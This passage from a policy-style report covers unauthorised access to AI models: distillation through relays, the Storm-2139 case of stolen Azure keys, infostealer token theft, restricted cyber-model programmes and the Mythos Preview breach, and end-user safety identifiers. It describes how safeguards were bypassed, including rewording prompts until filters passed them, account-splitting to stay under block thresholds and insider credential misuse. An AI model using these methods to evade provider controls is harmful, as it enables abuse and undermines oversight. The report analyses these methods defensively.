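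A small amount of good data may still be valuable. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It also found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the copied exchanges contain little about them, and that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to it. If so, banning the accounts afterwards does not reduce the risk from a model already trained on their exchanges.

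### Whether anyone can stop it

Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, doubts that the US government can do much about distillation. He sees it as a by-product of the relay trade, which has enough other customers to survive without the AI companies' business. He thinks penalties against particular companies are more promising, but they could damage relations with China. For this reason, the US government held back in June from putting more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist.

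Bans have so far interrupted distillation campaigns. When Anthropic closed Alibaba's first pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together, instead of banning them one at a time. This should at least make switching pools harder, if Anthropic also finds the reserve accounts.

Buying other people's conversations avoids even that risk. Qian could not verify who bought relay logs, but Anthropic has since said that SenseTime bought Claude transcripts from data vendors. The vendors got them from intermediaries that had recorded their users' exchanges. Anthropic also says that MiniMax set up its own relay through a shell company, apparently to collect such exchanges. Its evidence for that motive is circumstantial: the relay offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and conceals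 its connection to MiniMax.

Account linking is little help when a company buys transcripts, because the requests came from ordinary users who wanted answers. Anthropic has therefore also tried to make the answers less useful to copy. Claude now gives every user a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. This protection doesn't depend on identifying accounts, but it also hides the full reasoning from honest customers who might want to check it.

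## Stolen keys and the Storm-2139 case

Distillers and relay operators mostly open or buy the accounts they use, so a provider can close those accounts with little harm to customers it wants to keep. A thief uses an honest customer's account without consent, and closing it would harm a customer who still needs it. Microsoft has documented one such case in unusual detail because it sued the people it held responsible.

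### How the case began

In July 2024, Phillip Misner, the head of Microsoft's AI incident response team, learned that someone was using a customer's stolen API key to make sexualised images of celebrities. The key worked with the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells businesses access to OpenAI's models, including the image generator DALL·E. According to Microsoft's May 2025 account, Misner's team revoked the key, but more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board.

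Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a Virginia federal court on 19 December 2024, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*. It sued under laws against computer intrusion, racketeering, trademark abuse and the circumvention of copyright protection. The court let Microsoft seize a website the group depended on, and the filings became public on 10 January 2025.

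Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), published on 27 February, names four people as the main developers of the group's tools: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. It calls the group Storm-2139. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed the same day, also describes two unnamed suppliers, one who appeared to live in Austria and one who lived in Illinois. Microsoft dropped its civil claims against the Illinois supplier to avoid complicating a possible criminal case. The seven remaining defendants were unnamed users of the service, three of whom did not appear to have made prohibited images. Both documents give only Microsoft's account of the case.

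### From an exposed key to a paid service

An Azure API key is a string of 52 random letters and numbers, too long to guess, but a developer who publishes code containing a key exposes it to anyone who looks. Microsoft has publicly explained the theft this way. In *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*, Masada wrote that the group had collected exposed credentials from public websites. In its complaint, however, Microsoft admits that it does not know exactly how the defendants obtained all the keys, and adds that at least one defendant had been active on a website that trades in stolen data. Some keys may therefore have come from break-ins, which would matter for the choice of remedy.

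The group had three layers. Creators wrote the software. Providers adapted it and supplied it to others, often at several price levels. Users made the images by typing requests into a simple program, which sent them to Microsoft through the group's relay. The relay worked like those in the resale market, except that the accounts behind it belonged to companies whose keys had been stolen. Microsoft alleges that the software also interfered with some of the service's protections, and that the sellers gave customers detailed instructions for making prohibited images.

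How many people bought access is unclear. An anonymous tipster told Microsoft's lawyers by email that a single relay had more than 3,500 users, but suspected members of the group were sending such tips to shift the blame onto one another. Microsoft also alleges that Yuen adapted the relay to work with Google's cloud as well as Azure, using what appeared to be stolen Google keys.

According to Microsoft, users made thousands of harmful images, including non-consensual intimate images of celebrities and misogynistic, violent and hateful pictures. Microsoft has not published the images or named the celebrities, but it has told the victims it knows of. Azure attaches a record of origin to the images it generates, which helped investigators trace many of them, although the group's software could remove that record. Microsoft is asking for $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 acts of circumvention,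 so its claim for circumvention alone starts at $500,000 to $6.25 million.

### Why a stolen account suits an abuser

Microsoft admits customers to the Azure OpenAI Service only if they meet its eligibility criteria. It also filters requests and answers and monitors each customer's pattern of use. Someone with a stolen key skips the eligibility check because the victim has already passed it. The thief's requests arrive under the name of an established business with a clean history, and the victim pays for them.

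The thief may also inherit the customer's special permissions. Microsoft lets some trusted customers fully control the content filters, and lets others, such as those handling confidential data, turn off the storage of prompts for abuse monitoring. Microsoft does not say whether any of the stolen keys came from these customers.

The filters don't depend on who is asking, so they still blocked many of the group's requests, but users reworded those until some got through. Per-user monitoring is partly meant to catch such repeated attempts. Here, the failed attempts were recorded against companies that had nothing to do with them, and any ban would have applied to those companies.

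Suppose an online shop runs its customer-service assistant on Azure and a thief has copied the shop's key. If Microsoft suspends the shop's account, the assistant stops answering, while the thief's relay switches to another stolen key. Revoking only the key is better because the shop can put a new one into its software, but the assistant is still interrupted until someone does so.

Account linking also needs more care when accounts are stolen. These accounts share no payment card or sign-up details because they belong to different companies. A provider might still link them through similar prompts or a shared relay's network address. But banning the whole group, as it might do in response to a distillation campaign, would punish every victim.

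Theft gives the provider one advantage over willing sharing, because the account holder wants to help. When Microsoft confirms a pattern of abuse, it emails the customer and usually allows time to explain or fix the problem before suspending access. A relay operator who received that email would have a reason to lie, whereas a company whose key was stolen would want to cancel it. The thief can still use the key until someone reads the email.

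### Where the case stands

Microsoft says the stolen keys were misused from 26 July to at least 17 September 2024, and that the misuse would have continued if it had not cancelled and replaced them. Three months later, it sued the people who could steal more keys. Microsoft alleges that they continued parts of the scheme until at least January 2025.

After the website was seized, members of the group blamed each other in their chat channels, and some posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Microsoft presents this reaction as evidence of a powerful deterrent. The reaction shows that the members were alarmed, but Microsoft has not published counts of stolen-key abuse from before and after the seizure.

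The case has no publicly reported outcome. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its actions updated by July 2026, describes the group as disrupted and mentions no judgment, arrest or sentence. It does report prison sentences in Egypt for members of a phishing group that Microsoft acted against a month before suing Storm-2139. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024), a case listing, gives no outcome either. Microsoft said in 2025 that it was referring people to law enforcement in the United States and other countries. Even if Microsoft wins, it may struggle to collect damages from defendants in Iran or Vietnam.

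### Stolen logins for sale in 2026

The trade in stolen AI access has continued since Storm-2139's website went offline. In September 2026 Okta, a company that sells login and identity products, published a study of credentials taken by infostealers, malicious programs that copy passwords, session tokens and keys from an infected computer. Criminals sell these credentials in bulk and give some away as free samples. Okta analysed one free sample, released on Telegram on 2 August, that covered 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries.

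| Provider | Different session tokens | Not yet expired on 2 August | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 9,829 | 9,213 | 4,144 |
| Microsoft | 2,491 | 1,763 | 1,753 |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 | 404 |
| Amazon | 349 | 254 | 245 |
| Character.ai | 38 | 31 | 34 |
| Cursor | 32 | 16 | 26 |

The largest numbers in the table are the least informative about AI, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon each use one login for many services. A token in the first row may belong to someone who only reads email. Okta's conclusion that most of the machines held AI-related tokens depends on counting these. Anthropic's tokens turned up on about 7% of the machines, which is a better guide to how often an infostealer finds a login for a dedicated AI service. OpenAI's tokens are not in the table because OpenAI stores them in a different, encrypted format. Okta found 2,937 login tokens in that format, most of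 them OpenAI's.

Okta also found 24 working API keys for Google Gemini, OpenAI, Groq and OpenRouter. They were much rarer than session tokens, but a program can use a key heavily without opening a browser, and an ordinary key does not expire within hours. A session token exposes more of the owner's private life, because the thief is logged in as the owner and can usually read saved chats. A strong password or passkey does not help once the thief has the token, because the service has already checked it.

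A single free sample can't show how common such theft is. The sellers may have kept the most valuable logins for paying customers, and an unexpired token may fail if the provider has already ended the session. Okta also has a commercial interest, since one of its recommendations is its own product for detecting hijacked sessions. This is a reason to be more careful with its advice than with its counts.

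Victims of stolen AI access can lose large sums. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes a software architect who was billed $25,000 in April and an organisation whose bill reached nearly $1 million before anyone stopped the fraud. Okta's study describes an AI testing organisation that lost $600,000 in credits through one stolen key. Some providers now log out affected users and remove their payment cards when they detect such abuse. Kirk also points out that when criminals use stolen AI access in other attacks, investigators find it much harder to trace the source and may begin with the victim of the theft.

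### What each remedy would have changed

*Secret scanning* uses software to search code for strings that look like keys, so that the owner or provider can cancel them. If Storm-2139 took its keys from public code, prompt scanning could have stopped much of the abuse before it started. But thieves run the same searches, so the defender has to get there first. In a simple model, both sides find an exposed key after a random delay, and a key that has gone undiscovered for an hour is no more likely than a new one to be found in the next minute. If thieves take *a* hours on average and the defender takes *d* hours to find and cancel the key, the defender wins with probability

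*a* / (*a* + *d*).

With invented averages of four hours for thieves and one for the defender, the defender has an 80% chance of canceling a given key in time. But a relay needs only one working key. If ten customers each expose a key, the chance of canceling all ten in time is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If thieves cut their average to one hour, the defender's chance for each key falls to 50%.

Thieves are probably getting faster at finding and using exposed keys. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) reports that attackers used AI agents to search GitHub for application secrets, then to act inside the organisations those secrets gave them access to. Companies that remove secrets from code before publishing it don't have to replace exposed keys before thieves use them, and Microsoft already advised its customers to check for secrets at that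 stage. Scanning public code would not have helped with keys stolen in a break-in. Gund and Maniath (2026), in *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*, describe attackers harvesting credentials from AI gateways, programs through which companies send their requests to models.

*Spending caps* would have protected the customers whose keys were stolen more than the people in the images. At a hypothetical price of 4 cents an image, a cap of $100 a month still allows 2,500 images from one key, which is on the scale that Microsoft alleges for the whole group. A cap would have greatly reduced the bill for the organisation that was charged a million dollars. However, a thief who uses up the allowance also stops the customer's own software until the customer raises the cap or the next month begins, though a low cap can at least alert the customer to unusual use.

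*Short-lived credentials* would have done more. Azure customers could already replace API keys with tokens from Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID. Microsoft recommended this for software in regular use, but keys remained the default for most Azure services. A token that expires after an hour is almost useless to someone who finds it in old code, whereas Storm-2139 used stolen keys for at least 53 days. However, the customer's software needs a longer-lasting secret to request new tokens, and if a developer publishes that secret, a thief can request tokens too. The AI agents that Microsoft observed were looking for secrets of this kind. Regularly replacing an ordinary key also limits the damage, but a monthly change would still have left thieves with weeks of access.

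*Credentials tied to a device* are useless to a thief who copies only the credential. A new standard called Device-Bound Session Credentials is bringing this protection to browser session tokens. Chrome has supported it on Windows since March 2026, but each website must also adopt it. The standard would have made many of the tokens in Okta's sample useless, but it would not have affected Storm-2139, which stole API keys. Proof-of-possession tokens offer similar protection for programs, and they would have stopped Storm-2139's relay unless the group had also stolen the secret needed to use them.

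A simpler measure would have come close to the same result. A customer can restrict a key to a list of approved network addresses, so that it fails from anywhere else. Storm-2139's relay sent requests from its own servers, so a stolen key with this restriction would probably not have worked, even if the customer had never noticed the leak. The restriction suits a company whose software runs on a few fixed servers. It is less practical for a developer who works from home, trains and cafés, and it does not stop a thief who has taken over one of the approved machines.

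## Cyber models restricted to approved users

OpenAI and Anthropic both run trusted access programmes for cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers look for the same flaws. The provider vets each account holder and relaxes the safeguards, so the model refuses fewer requests. Anyone who steals or borrows such an account can get help that they couldn't get through an ordinary one.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of how often OpenAI's models comply with advanced requests, such as getting around a login or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of the requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which was trained for security work and is reserved for approved customers, completed 95%. The test did not measure the quality of the help. In four tests of skill, the cyber model did better on two and Sol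 did better on the other two, at least under the standard settings. The main advantage of an approved account is therefore access to a model that complies with more of these requests.

Anthropic similarly separates its public model, Fable, from its restricted model, Mythos. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that they are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against cyber and biological misuse and is open to anyone, while customers have to apply for Mythos.

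### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI now runs Trusted Access for Cyber in two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking that a repair works. Daybreak Red also covers authorised attempts to break into systems, known as penetration testing, and advanced research into vulnerabilities. Adults can apply for Blue as individuals, but only organisations can apply for Red. OpenAI lists what each tier unlocks:

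| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and supported earlier general models | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, except in an organisation approved for Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
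| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had delayed Astra after it reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests, which probably explains why Blue does so little for Astra's users.

After approval, an organisation's administrator still has to enable Daybreak for particular employees or API projects, and it stays off until someone turns it on for a request. An employee without the right role gets the ordinary refusals, provided the administrator has assigned roles carefully.

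Individuals verify their identity through Persona, the company that also handles consumer identity checks. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes a government ID check, bank-style customer checks, and signals such as the health of the person's device. For an organisation, a representative describes the business and the planned work, then shows a government ID. OpenAI removed some individuals from Blue after finding a technical fault in its verification, apologised and told them to apply again.

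The contract for organisations is meant to limit access to the people OpenAI has approved. OpenAI's *Kërko akses të besuar për sigurinë kibernetike*, an Albanian version of the application form with the legal terms in English, defines "Approved Access Credentials" as the organisation's ID, its API keys and the specific end-user IDs that OpenAI has approved. The organisation may give access only to its own staff who need it. It may not share the credentials with third parties, and it needs OpenAI's written consent to share or sell the capabilities they unlock. If it suspects unauthorised use, it must tell OpenAI immediately.

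These terms are more precise than a general ban on sharing because they tie access to named users as well as to a company. But an end-user ID identifies only a login, which someone else could be using, so OpenAI relies partly on financial liability. A customer that breaks the terms must cover OpenAI's liabilities to third parties, and the ordinary contract's limits on liability don't apply. That gives an employer a good reason to supervise its staff, but it may do little to deter an employee who doesn't expect to be caught by the employer.

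### The hardware-key requirement

OpenAI also requires individual members to log in with a hardware security key, a small device that plugs into a computer or taps against a phone. When the user registers it, the device creates a pair of cryptographic keys, gives the public one to OpenAI and keeps the private one. At each login, OpenAI sends a random number, the device signs it with the private key, and OpenAI checks the signature with the public key. The signature also covers the website's address, so a signature collected by a fake login page won't work on the real site. Malware on the user's laptop can't copy the private key, because the key never leaves the device.

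OpenAI tightened its login requirements for individuals with access to its most capable cyber models, and moved the deadline twice. On 30 April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) announced a setting that turns off password login and account recovery by email or text message, shortens login sessions, and alerts the user to new ones. These individuals would have to use the setting from 1 June, but a passkey stored in software was enough. OpenAI later said it would require hardware keys from 1 September, then gave existing members until 1 October.

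That last date has passed, so an individual member now needs a paid plan, Advanced Account Security and at least one physical key certified under FIDO2, an industry login standard. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager can serve as the second login method but doesn't meet the hardware requirement. New applicants must meet these conditions before starting the identity check. Members who turn off Advanced Account Security or remove their last qualifying key can lose their approval, and must verify their identity again to get it back.

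Excluding software passkeys also makes casual sharing harder. A user can lend a physical key to a friend but can't send a copy, and may be unable to log in while the friend has it. A stolen session token still works, but for less time, because Advanced Account Security ends sessions sooner.

This protection also makes account recovery harder for honest users. Someone who loses every login method can get back in with a saved recovery key, but has to wait 48 hours. Someone who also loses the recovery keys may never get back in, because OpenAI's support staff can't override the setting.

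In April, OpenAI said organisations could instead attest that their company login resists phishing (attempts to trick people into handing over credentials). The published hardware-key rule is therefore strictest for individuals, who can apply only for Blue, while the most permissive models go to organisations. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also guards against stolen API keys by requiring API requests to come from approved network addresses.

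### The Mythos Preview incident

Anthropic had already faced a reported breach of a restricted model. On 7 April 2026 it announced *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026), a programme that gave Claude Mythos Preview to companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic had found that the model could outperform all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and had no plans to release it generally.

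Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on one anonymous person and documents it had seen. The evidence included screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026).

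According to the source, one member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group used this person's credentials, along with details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training company, to help work out where to find Mythos online. The source also said that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models and had avoided cybersecurity tasks, reportedly to escape detection. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote on 23 April, in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, that the group reportedly still had access.

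Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", and said it had no indication of activity beyond the vendor or any effect on its own systems. In its statement, it did not confirm that the group got in or mention a contractor's credentials, the Mercor data or other models. There appears to be no public account of how the investigation ended, and Anthropic updated its Glasswing page in October without mentioning the incident. The demonstration makes the access itself hard to dismiss, but the details of how it happened depend on one anonymous source.

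If the source is right, the incident involved more than the handover of a login, because a contractor's login and a guessed address should not be enough to open a restricted model. It is unclear whether the contractor was allowed to use Mythos. If not, Anthropic or its vendor could have stopped the group by checking each account against a list of the models it may use, but that check would have let the group in if the contractor had permission. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* treats the incident as a warning against relying on vendors' environments instead of technical controls.

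### Hardware keys and willing insiders

A hardware key would have stopped an outsider who had tricked the contractor into revealing a password. But the contractor reportedly belonged to the group, and an insider with a key can log in and type a friend's request or let the friend use the computer. The key would still have hindered the group, because people in different places could not all have logged in with a copied password. Employer-controlled laptops would have added another obstacle if they prevented the insider from sharing a session token or giving someone remote access.

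Large programmes also have many potential insiders. David Lindner, the head of security at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access to Mythos inside the partner companies, which made a leak almost inevitable. A simple calculation supports him. Suppose each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, independently of the others. Among *n* people, the chance of at least one leak is

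1 − 0.999ⁿ.

If each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misusing their access, the chance that at least one person does is about 86% for 2,000 people and about 2.5% for 25. The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented, but even a very trustworthy workforce becomes a risk if it is large enough. Lindner argued that if a random forum could get in, China already had. That is a guess, since one group getting in through a contractor's login doesn't show that anyone else had the same opportunity.

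Monitoring might not have caught the group either. A provider that searches for dangerous requests will not notice people who ask a cyber model harmless questions. The provider would be more likely to notice one contractor's credential in use from several homes at once, although a contractor with a travelling team could produce much the same pattern.

### Who can use Claude Mythos now

Anthropic kept expanding the programme after the incident. It added about 150 organisations in 15 countries, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing*. The US government's June order led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5. Later that month, the company began to restore access for selected organisations with the government's permission (Moon, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*, 2026).

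Since October, customers have applied through a programme with three tiers, all of which now include Mythos 5.2. Existing Glasswing members move to the highest. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets these conditions:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
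| Applicants | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations, with a review involving the US government |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Main security conditions | Login with more than one factor, and API keys that last no more than seven days | Phishing-resistant login, background checks, company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic | The same, plus a single company login and malware protection |

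An exploit is a working method of using a flaw to break into a system. Applicants for every tier must verify their identity or business. Anthropic also requires them to let it retain their data to look for misuse, though some organisations are exempt from this requirement.

Several of the rules address the weakness the Mythos incident exposed. In the upper two tiers, an organisation can add only members of the team named in its application. If it uses outside testers, Anthropic expects the testing firm to submit its own application, so a contractor's staff would go through their own employer's checks. Anthropic's developer console counts administrators towards the user limit and cuts off every workspace in the programme if the organisation exceeds that limit.

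However, the limits apply to each organisation separately. If 40 organisations each had 75 approved users, the programme would include 3,000 people. With the invented 1 in 1,000 risk, the chance of at least one leak would be about 95%. Small teams still make it easier to work out who was responsible for a leak.

Defense Access is much looser. On Anthropic's Team plan for smaller companies, approval covers every user, and the administrator can't restrict it to the security staff. An accountant at a 20-person company could therefore use Mythos with relaxed cyber safeguards, though with more restrictions than a penetration tester in a higher tier. Anthropic can see whether a workspace allows API keys, but for many conditions, such as background checks and control of devices, it relies on the organisation's own attestation.

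Customers in the upper two tiers must already turn off API keys in the developer console. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will ban long-lived keys and require phishing-resistant login. Anthropic recommends workload identity federation, in which a program proves its identity through the customer's own systems and receives a temporary credential.

### Arguments over selective access

Defenders have a strong case for access to these models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on its public models block most cyber work, and Axios reported that many defenders had faced high refusal rates from the leading models.

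Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) says that some participants in the earlier programme reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. One analyst at the consultancy Booz Allen used Mythos Preview to review eight production systems in 12 days, work that the firm says would normally have taken a larger team several months. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser with an early version of the model. These figures come from Anthropic and its partners, and they don't show how many flaws other tools would have found. Even so, withholding the model until it was safe for everyone would have delayed substantial security work. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general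 release.

Finding a flaw helps only if someone repairs it before an attacker finds it. In October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough, even though its partners had found many vulnerabilities. Leaked access to the model would be especially harmful before these flaws are repaired, because an outsider could use the same model to search for them.

How much a leak matters also depends on what other models attackers can use. Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) describes a letter in which more than 100 security experts and executives asked the government to lift its June order. They called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and many said they regularly used other models, including open-source ones. If they are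 right, restricting Mythos gives defenders less of a head start than Anthropic hopes, and withholding it from defenders does more harm than good.

Selective access also gives Anthropic and OpenAI a say in who can defend themselves well. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models is now a source of advantage in the security business, alongside talent and data. Independent researchers, however skilled, can't apply for the highest tier at either company, and OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Looser admission would be fairer to the people this excludes but would add accounts that someone could lend or steal. OpenAI accepts that its vetting will not prevent all misuse and treats vetting as an addition to its other safeguards.

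Anthropic has tried to avoid part of this trade-off by giving some customers the model's results without access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users can prompt a model directly. In August, Anthropic began letting business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 through Claude Security, which returns a list of flaws and suggested repairs. The scanner is too restrictive for penetration testers, who need to try out attacks. But someone who borrowed an employee's login could not use it to ask Mythos for an exploit. They could still read about unrepaired flaws in the employer's software, which may be enough for a thief targeting that company.

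## Applications that serve many people through one API key

Providers check the customers of their trusted access programmes, but most people who use a model through someone else's product never deal with the provider. A company that makes a tutoring app, for example, gets an API key from OpenAI, keeps it on its own server and attaches it to every pupil's question. The pupils have accounts with the app but not with OpenAI, which sees thousands of conversations arriving from one customer. Providers permit this pooling, and the developer, unlike an unauthorised relay, has no reason to hide its users, so it can tell the provider which requests come from the same person.

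### What an end-user identifier contains

The developer's software identifies end users to OpenAI by adding a field called `safety_identifier` to each request. According to OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, the field should contain a string unique to each user, which the developer makes by hashing the username or email address. The same address always produces the same hash, so OpenAI can recognise a returning user without receiving the address. For visitors who haven't logged in, the developer can send a session ID instead. OpenAI recommends the field for products with individual users but doesn't require it. According to OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier*, it replaces an older field called `user`.

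Anthropic has two optional systems for distinguishing a developer's customers. The older one is the `metadata.user_id` field, which takes a random or hashed code. Anthropic tells developers to leave out names, email addresses and phone numbers. The newer one, user profiles, launched on 20 October 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. The developer registers a customer once, receives a profile ID, and sends that ID with each request in the `anthropic-user-profile-id` header. The fields listed in Anthropic's *Create User Profile* include the developer's own reference for the customer, a country, a sign-up date, an account status, and hashes of the customer's name and email address. The developer may also give the customer's real name.

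### What happens after a flag

OpenAI's response depends on the type of risk. For suspicious biological or chemical requests, OpenAI may first hold back a user's answers while it runs extra checks. If OpenAI is highly confident that the user has broken its rules, it blocks the user's identifier, and later requests with that identifier return an error. OpenAI says it currently has no way to unblock a single identifier.

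OpenAI treats cyber risks less severely. According to its *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw a user's access to the affected models after human review and warnings. If the developer sends no identifiers, the whole organisation may lose access instead. A developer who thinks this is a mistake can ask support to restore access before the seven-day period ends.

Anthropic can restrict or ban a single profile. Since 21 October, developers have been able to look up which of their customers have been restricted or banned, and some can receive an automatic message when a restriction starts or ends. Without this information, a developer sees only failed requests and may waste time looking for a fault in its own software.

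### One abuser among 10,000 users

Suppose the tutoring app has 10,000 users. In one month, one of them sends 12 requests for help with a dangerous chemical, and the provider's classifier flags all 12. Ten other users each set off the classifier once by accident. The provider applies the hypothetical three-flag rule to the smallest unit it can identify.

If the app sends no user identifiers, the provider counts 22 flags on one account and suspends the app. The abuser and 9,999 other people lose access. The other users would have lost it even without the abuser, because the ten accidental flags were enough to trigger a suspension. The provider could raise the threshold to 30 for such a large customer, but then it would suspend nobody and the abuser would carry on. In practice, OpenAI emails the organisation a warning and usually waits about seven days before cutting off access. A developer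 who has recorded who sent each request can use that time to find the abuser and close their account.

If the application sends truthful identifiers, the provider can distinguish the abuser from the ten users who each set off the classifier once by accident. It blocks the abuser's identifier at the third flag, so the last nine of the abuser's 12 requests fail. Nobody else is suspended.

*Renewed identifiers.* After each block, the abuser signs up again with a new email address, and the app sends a new identifier. The abuser can send all 12 requests from four accounts and, once the provider has blocked those four identifiers, open a fifth account. As in the earlier splitting example, an abuser who stops at two flags per account never triggers a block. In either case the app still has 22 flags. OpenAI warns that an entire organisation can lose access after repeated violations, so the other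 9,999 users could be suspended too, which the identifiers were meant to prevent.

OpenAI therefore tells developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. It suggests requiring people to log in, perhaps through an existing Google or Facebook account, and says a credit card or ID check reduces the risk further. Developers can also use one identifier for a person who has several accounts. If a developer recognises a returning abuser, for instance by their payment card, it could send the old identifier again, and OpenAI's block would then apply to the new account.

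### Missing, false and unconnected identifiers

The provider has to take the developer's word for all of this. Anthropic's *User Profiles* describes profile details as the developer's own statements, which Anthropic doesn't verify. A developer who wanted to protect a well-paying abuser could attach a new identifier to every request, so that 12 flagged requests from that one person would appear to come from 12 people. The provider might notice that none of the app's users came back, but it would have no individual to block, so the right response would be to suspend the whole organisation.

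Honest mistakes can be as damaging. OpenAI's sample code uses the identifier `user_123456`. A developer who copied it unchanged would give every user the same identifier, and one abuser could get them all blocked. The developer could fix this by sending new identifiers, but a developer who didn't want to enforce a block could get around it the same way. Identifiers therefore work best with developers who already want to remove abusers, and most legitimate businesses have a reason to, because they otherwise risk losing the whole app.

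Even truthful identifiers don't normally follow a person from one application to another. Someone blocked in the tutoring app can move to a writing app built on the same model, where the provider sees a new user. A person can also spread the steps of a harmful project over both apps. If the two developers hashed the same email address in the same way, their codes would match and the provider could connect them. But many developers would sensibly mix in a secret of their own before hashing, and the codes would then differ:

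identifier = *H*(developer's secret, email address).

Identifiers can also fail to link a user's requests within a single app. OpenAI doesn't carry them over from one of its APIs to another, so a developer who sends one with text requests must also send it with image requests. If the developer forgets, a pupil's image requests carry no identifier linking them to the same pupil's text questions.

### Access through cloud companies and resellers

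Many developers buy access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models indirectly, through a cloud company such as Amazon or a gateway that gives them one connection to several providers. These intermediaries can still pass on the identifier. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes how Vercel, a web-hosting company, takes one identifier from the developer and puts it in whichever field the model's provider uses, even when Amazon, Microsoft or Google hosts the model.

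A code is of limited use to Anthropic if another company holds the records. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the cloud company processes the data when customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or the version that Google manages. Anthropic also requires 30 days' retention for its strongest models on these services, but says the data stays in the cloud company's environment. But AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says that to use certain models, including Claude Fable 5, customers must choose a setting that instructs AWS to retain data and share it with the model provider as that provider requires. This sharing is also an exception to the promise of confidentiality that CNAS described. It is unclear from the two descriptions how much data Anthropic receives in practice. If it receives little, it cannot easily compare an abuser's requests through Bedrock with the same person's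 requests through its own API.

Resale can also recreate the original problem among a customer's own users. Anthropic has one kind of profile for an individual who uses the developer's product and another for a company to which the developer resells Claude. If a reseller registers the tutoring company under the second kind, Anthropic can ban the company without cutting off the reseller's other customers. But the profile doesn't distinguish the company's 10,000 pupils, so one abuser could still cause them all to lose access.

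### When the provider keeps no history

A provider can use an identifier to see which requests belong together, but it can compare them only if it keeps something from each. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may contain prompts and answers. Approved business customers can have their content left out of these logs under an arrangement called zero data retention. Many hospitals and banks want this because of promises they have made to their patients and clients.

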